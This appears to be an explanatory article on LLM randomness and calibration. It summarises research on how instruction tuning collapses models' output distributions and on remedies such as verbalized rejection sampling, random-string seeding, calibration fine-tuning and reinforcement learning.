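Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase. Qwen2.5-Coder is a Qwen2.5 base model trained further on large amounts of text and code, but not on instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. Jang and colleagues also gradually added the weight changes from instruction tuning to a base model, keeping the prompt the same. The error rose as they added more of the change, and rose further when they went 25% beyond the full change.

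Instruction-tuned models had larger average errors than their base models in all three families compared, including a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. Some individual tasks showed the opposite. On a 70/30 choice, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was almost perfect, with a distance of 0.02, while its base model scored 0.15. These comparisons used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The stages of OLMo 2's training also build on one another, so the figures show at which stages errors grow, but not how much error each method would cause by itself.

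### How the answers converge

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) examined which distribution a model ends up with. They studied 15 random choices, including a die roll, in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1. For each choice they tried 100 openings, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to much more formal ones, and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

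The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. One opening might produce a peak at 7 and another a peak at 1. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all openings produced the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced for some opening. Later training stages mostly moved more probability onto that distribution's existing peaks. The probability on those peaks was about 1.4 times as high in the final model as in the base model for OLMo 2, and about 1.3 times as high for Tulu 3. This pattern did not hold for numbers from 1 to 500.

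Samanta and colleagues compare this to a crystal growing around a seed. The convergence is clear, but the evidence for a seed is weaker. They chose the closest of 100 base distributions after seeing the result of fine-tuning, and one of the 100 might be close by chance. But they also report that a seed found in one model family can predict the result of fine-tuning in the other, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

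The loss of variety hurts models in games that reward unpredictability. West and Potts had models play hide-and-seek against a program that read their token probabilities and searched the most likely spot. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base Llama won 75.5%, and Meta's tuned version won 31%. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

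Tuned models spread their numbers much more evenly when they wrote ten in one reply, but mainly because they avoided repeats. Their most common kind of list had no repeats, which ten fair draws from 0 to 10 would produce only about once in 650 attempts. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, as fair draws do.

### Randomness within a reply

Sampling would supply enough randomness for a die roll if the model's probabilities were right, so the model's lack of an internal source of randomness can't be the main cause of the failures.

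Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, confirmed this for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model. For 27 distributions with at most 12 outcomes, they calculated the exact probability the model gave each outcome. The median total variation distance from the target was 0.37, so the probabilities were wrong before any sampling.

The lack of randomness matters more once a model's probabilities have collapsed. If nearly every token in a reply is almost certain, sampling adds little variation. A prompt can address this by supplying outside randomness or by making the model write something less predictable before it answers.

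### Verbalized rejection sampling

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to simulate 101 coins whose chance of heads ranged from 0% to 100%, using 1 and 0 in the prompts instead of heads and tails. They made 100 separate requests per coin, then added up the gaps between the observed and stated shares of heads across all the coins. A perfect random generator would score about 3. Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of heads and 12.5 when it gave the probabilities of both heads and tails. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

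Their remedy, verbalized rejection sampling, puts a standard statistical method into words. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it works as follows:

1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin.
2. The prompt describes the fair coin and the 70/30 coin, gives the result of the flip, and asks the model whether to accept it.
3. The model should always accept heads and should accept tails with probability 3/7, or about 43%.
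4. If the model rejects the result, the software flips again and sends a new request.

For every 7 heads that the model accepts, it should accept about 3 tails, which gives the 70/30 split. In general, it should accept a result $x$ with probability

$$\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target distribution, $Q$ is the fair coin's, and $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$, here 1.4.

Averaged over four wordings, Llama's score fell from 19.8 to 6.1. All four models improved, in most cases by more than half.

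The model still has to make a random decision with this method, but an error in that decision has less effect on the result. If the model accepts tails 53% of the time instead of 43%, the share of heads is 65.4% instead of 70%, so an error of 10 points shrinks to less than 5. For a fair coin, the model should accept every flip, and the software supplies all the randomness.

To separate the effect of the outside coin from that of the new prompt, Xiao and colleagues always proposed the same side and adjusted the stated odds to match. Llama scored 11.9, so the prompt helped even without the coin. The reason is unclear. The model often left $M$ out of its calculation, and when the instructions made it include $M$, the score rose to 18.5, close to its original value.

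The gains were smaller on a harder task, simulating the number of heads in a series of coin flips. The method cut the error by 61% for one flip but by only 33% for five. It also needs up to two requests per draw on average. Software that can flip a fair coin can just as easily simulate a 70/30 coin.

### Writing a random string first

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string and then use it to choose an answer, with no external source of randomness. One method that models came up with is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after division. For the string "k7Qz", the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122 add up to 365, and dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. For a 70/30 coin, remainders from 0 to 6 can mean heads and those from 7 to 9 tails, so the result is heads.

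The randomness comes from the sampling step, which picks each character of the string. Combining many characters also reduces the effect of their individual biases. If the characters are independent and each has an odd code 70% of the time, the chance that the sum of $n$ codes is odd differs from 50% by $0.4^n/2$. The difference is 20 percentage points for one character and about 0.5 for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result and a similar one for strings in which each character depends on the ones before it.

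The string itself has to vary, however, because a model that nearly always wrote the same string would nearly always give the same answer. This may be why Gu and colleagues had less success when models chose their own seeds for a random number generator, since a seed can be a single familiar number such as 42.

Misaki and Akiba measured the improvement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the figures without the string and then with it:

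| Model | Two equal options | Two unequal options | Nine unequal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.006, then 0.003 | 0.111, then 0.004 | 0.297, then 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.016, then 0.004 | 0.117, then 0.010 | 0.290, then 0.034 |
| o4-mini | 0.003, then 0.001 | 0.086, then 0.013 | 0.062, then 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.002, then 0.003 | 0.110, then 0.002 | 0.261, then 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.036, then 0.003 | 0.070, then 0.002 | 0.138, then 0.018 |

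GPT-4o's original score of 0.117 for two unequal options is exactly what a model would get by always choosing the likelier side of a 70/30 coin. QwQ-32B with two equal options was the only case that got worse, and the change was smaller than the variation between its runs.

Baldelli and colleagues later found the method less dependable on smaller models. It helped when a model reliably followed the instructions, but each draw took more computation, and the results were worse than those from training the model directly.

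### Training on known distributions

Baldelli and colleagues used a method they call calibration fine-tuning to train 12 instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a named distribution. The requests covered 24 families of distributions, such as bell curves with different centres and widths, and another 12 families were kept for testing. They compared two kinds of training target.

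With soft targets, the model learns the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the valid answers are 12, 15 and 30, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 half the time and 3 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6.

With hard targets, software draws numbers from the distribution, and the model trains on them as ordinary examples. Over many examples, both methods train the model toward the same probabilities, because the log score is proper. Hard targets carry less information per example, so Baldelli and colleagues used about ten times as many training steps.

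Both methods reduced the error, measured as Wasserstein distance, by a median factor of two to four on the held-out families and on new settings of the training families. The models had learned more than the wording of the training prompts, since under four rewordings the tuned models' worst results were better than the original models' best.

The training also affected requests with no stated distribution. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 prompts asking for things such as a random city or animal and sent each one 100 times. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. Eight of the 12 models gave significantly more varied answers with both methods, but the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models gave less varied ones. Because these prompts don't specify how often each answer should appear, greater variety doesn't prove better calibration.

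More variety didn't always make the answers more useful. On NoveltyBench, a test that scores answers on both variety and quality, the overall score rose for eight models but fell from 3.8 to 2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B after training with soft targets, even though its answers became more varied.

The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where scores fell substantially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may have discouraged the models from reasoning at length. Most of the models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the method did not simply flatten all of their probabilities.

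### Rewarding under-used answers

Arabi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning instead. Despite the title of their paper, *Sample What You Say*, they took the target from the prompt rather than from the model's own description. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B usually named the right type of distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were as far from the target as its draws, so they would have been a poor guide. The gap between describing and drawing may therefore depend on how much calculation the description requires.

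Their method samples 64 replies to the same prompt and rewards each one according to whether its answer is too rare or too common among the others. A reply with answer $x$ receives

$$2\,\big(q(x) - \hat{p}(x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of the other 63 replies that gave the same answer. Suppose the target is a 70/30 coin and the group contains 60 heads and 4 tails. Each head scores $2(0.70 - 59/63) = -0.47$, and each tail scores $2(0.30 - 3/63) = 0.50$, so training makes tails more likely.

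The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from every reward, so if the whole group shared a single score, every reward would become zero and the model would learn nothing. The same happens when a severely collapsed model answers heads in all 64 replies, because they all receive the same reward. A model that almost never answers tails would therefore learn very slowly.

Qwen2.5-1.5B had not collapsed that far, and training improved it considerably. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, its probability of heads fell from 68% to 4%. Arabi and colleagues measured how much further its draws were from the target than chance would produce. Training removed 79% of this excess on most of the training distributions and 36% on five families left out of training.

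They also trained the same model directly on the target probabilities, which is close to the soft-target method. The error on the unseen families was slightly higher (0.41 against 0.38). Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 10 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This suggests that a model can learn to make better draws without losing much of its other abilities, but the evidence is from one small model. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on survey answers and coloured balls did lower MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points.

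### Training stated confidence

ConfTuner, the Brier-score training that Li and colleagues developed for stated probabilities, teaches almost the opposite behaviour. If $q_i$ is the model's probability of writing the confidence $i$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

A model minimizes this loss by putting all its probability on one number. Calibration fine-tuning instead applies the loss to the token probabilities, so a model minimizes it by matching the target distribution. A model could learn both behaviors, just as it can always state "1/6" for a die and still roll each face equally often.

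Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On new questions from that set, Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041. The average error across five question sets fell from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Mistral model, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model.

Further training can also repair the damage that preference training does to a model's confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduced a preference-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024. When the training targeted calibration error alone, the error fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, no better than random guessing.

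Baldelli et al. and Arabi et al. report results for sampling and general ability, but not whether their training improved confidence in factual answers. Li et al. don't report whether ConfTuner changed random draws. A simple experiment could fill this gap by measuring both kinds of calibration before and after each type of training. The result is hard to predict. Preference training seems to harm both kinds, so a method that reverses its effects might improve both. But ConfTuner's loss acts only on the confidence number, so it doesn't directly train the model to make die rolls fairer. Calibration fine-tuning could even make factual answers worse if the model learned to spread probability across several answers when only one is right.
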